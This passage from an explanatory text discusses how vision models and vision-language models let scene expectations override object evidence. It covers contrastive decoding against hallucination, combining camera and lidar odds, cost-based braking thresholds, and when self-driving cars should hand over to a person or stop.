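Sometimes the network already contains the evidence, and rechecking its internal calculations would be enough to correct the error. *CounterCount* tested 16 models on ordinary pictures and on pictures with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5% on the unusual pictures, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. The models' internal activity contained part of the evidence for the right count, but their attention to the counted parts was weaker when they gave the usual number.

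Bersch and colleagues tried to recover such evidence in a Vision Transformer. When the network's top two answers were close, they compared the patches supporting each one. They switched the answers if the patches for the second formed a more compact cluster and the two classes were not too similar. Across 75,000 pasted pictures, this corrected 4,277 errors in which many patches had supported the right object, and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule's settings on the same pictures and present it as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical remedy. The rule also improved accuracy in four other transformers, but the researchers did not measure its effect on ordinary photographs in this test.

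### Subtracting the answer for a distorted image

*Contrastive decoding* tries to remove expectations while a vision-language model is choosing its words. The model processes the question once with the original image and again with a version that has lost much of its visual detail. Words that remain likely without a clear image presumably owe their scores to expectations. For each possible word w, the method calculates

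adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the distorted image

where α sets the strength of the subtraction. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a version that adds noise to the image. On one set of difficult questions, it raised the accuracy of the model InstructBLIP from 70.6% to 75.1%.

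The formula does not actually remove the contextual prior, even in the ideal case. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two answers' scores is the log-odds of "yes". Suppose the noise destroys all evidence about the object but leaves the scene's prior intact. The formula then gives

adjusted odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + α)

With α = 1, the prior counts once and the object evidence counts twice. In the earlier baseball example, the scene favored a ball by 20 to 1 and the search favored absence by 5 to 1. The adjusted odds are 20 × (1/5)², or 0.8 to 1, so the answer correctly changes to "no". But misleading object evidence would also count twice.

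Real models don't meet the ideal conditions for contrastive decoding. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the model LLaVA 1.5 mostly answered "no" to distorted images, whatever the scene suggested. Contrastive decoding subtracts those answers, which pushed the model toward "yes". This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a test where the model had said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on one where it had said "yes" too often. Telling the model to answer "yes" whenever possible produced similar gains.

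Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, checked whether the subtraction singled out false reports. The noisy-image version pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's false "yes" answers further toward "yes". Adding the same constant to every answer worked better than any of the three methods they tested. For image captions, always choosing the most probable word also worked better. It reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 57% to 50%, while noisy-image decoding hardly changed it.

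Other ways of distorting the input may work better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, gave LLaVA 1.5 questions with five possible objects, including absent ones that often occur in similar scenes:

| Second pass | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noisy image | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Only the least relevant image tokens | 81.5% | 77.2% |
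| Image tokens altered according to attention (AvisC) | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC also improved accuracy in the three other models tested. On separate yes-or-no questions, it slightly reduced both misses and false reports, while the noisy image reduced misses but increased false reports. Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC, so the two studies don't conflict on it. CONCOR's correct answers are ordinary objects in ordinary photographs. It tests whether a method avoids reporting objects that are likely but absent, and a method could pass and still miss a train in an office. All the models in CONCOR are also several years old.

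### Obstacles without names and sensors that disagree

A category-free obstacle detector can help a car avoid hitting an elephant without identifying it. The detector divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether something solid occupies each one. An elephant, a fallen mattress and a pedestrian all fill cells, so the car can detect them even if it has no category for them. The drawback is more unnecessary braking, because a drifting plastic bag may fill cells too.

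The Tempe crash shows that detecting an unnamed object is not enough, because Uber's software treated anything labeled "other" as stationary. A category-free detector also has to predict an object's movement from its earlier positions, without waiting for a label. Even then, it would have helped little with many of Waymo's recalls, because it helps with unfamiliar kinds of objects but not with situations whose meaning the software can't interpret. For example, a ramp closure sign changes what a car may do without blocking the lane, and a police car weaving across a freeway is an instruction to drivers as well as an obstacle.

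A second kind of sensor can provide evidence that the first one lacks. A lidar can measure a gray animal on gray asphalt even if a camera can barely distinguish them. But combining sensors carelessly can count the scene twice. If the camera and lidar systems have each included the contextual prior in their odds, the correct combination is

combined odds = camera odds × lidar odds / prior odds

Suppose the prior odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 10,000, the camera's evidence favors a pedestrian by 5 to 1, and the lidar's by 200 to 1. The camera system outputs odds of 1 to 2,000 and the lidar system 1 to 50. Multiplying the two outputs gives 1 to 100,000, and dividing by the prior odds corrects this to 1 to 10.

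The formula assumes that the sensors make independent errors. Two networks trained on the same roads may share blind spots, even if one uses a laser and the other uses a camera. Engineers can test for this by checking how often both networks miss the same object.

### Choosing when to brake

The freeway example set the threshold for braking by the cost of each mistake. In general, if F is the cost of braking for nothing and M is the cost of missing a pedestrian, braking is better when

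probability of a pedestrian > F / (F + M)

A lower threshold reduces misses at the price of more false alarms. The following invented example covers a million stretches of freeway, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. A miss costs 1,000 times as much as an unnecessary stop:

| Setting | Pedestrians missed | Unnecessary stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 30,010 |
| Middle | 10 | 500 | 10,500 |
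| Loose | 1 | 20,000 | 21,000 |

The car misses the fewest pedestrians on the loose setting, but the middle setting causes the least harm overall. With better object evidence, the car could miss fewer pedestrians for the same number of unnecessary stops.

The car can also slow down instead of braking hard. If slowing down is a tenth as bad as an unnecessary stop and prevents a quarter of the expected harm, it is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.04%. In the freeway example, weak object evidence of 5 to 1 gave a probability of 0.05%, too low for hard braking but high enough to slow down. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to collect evidence before the car reaches the object.

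A cost-based threshold doesn't need examples of a particular violation, so it works for any hazard to which the system assigns a reasonable probability. But it can't correct a probability that is close to zero because the system counted the prior twice.

### Handing over or stopping

When a system can't resolve a conflict, it can hand the decision to a person. A radiologist can usually take a minute to review an X-ray, but a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres in three seconds. Someone who has watched the car drive safely for hours may not be looking at the road, as in Tempe, and people often miss hazards they rarely encounter. Handing over is more useful if the system can first slow the car to give the person time to understand the scene.

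Stopping avoids the need for a quick human response, but a stopped car can be a hazard on a fast road. Companies can avoid this problem by keeping cars away from places they can't handle, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway trips. That prevents both known and unknown errors on those roads, but passengers also lose the trips that would have gone well.

Both handing over and stopping need a trigger, and a system's confidence score won't provide one when the system is confidently wrong. The trigger could instead be a label that keeps changing, or disagreement between results from a crop and the full scene, or from a camera and a lidar. In Tempe, slowing the car after the second label change would have given the software about three more seconds to identify what was in the road.
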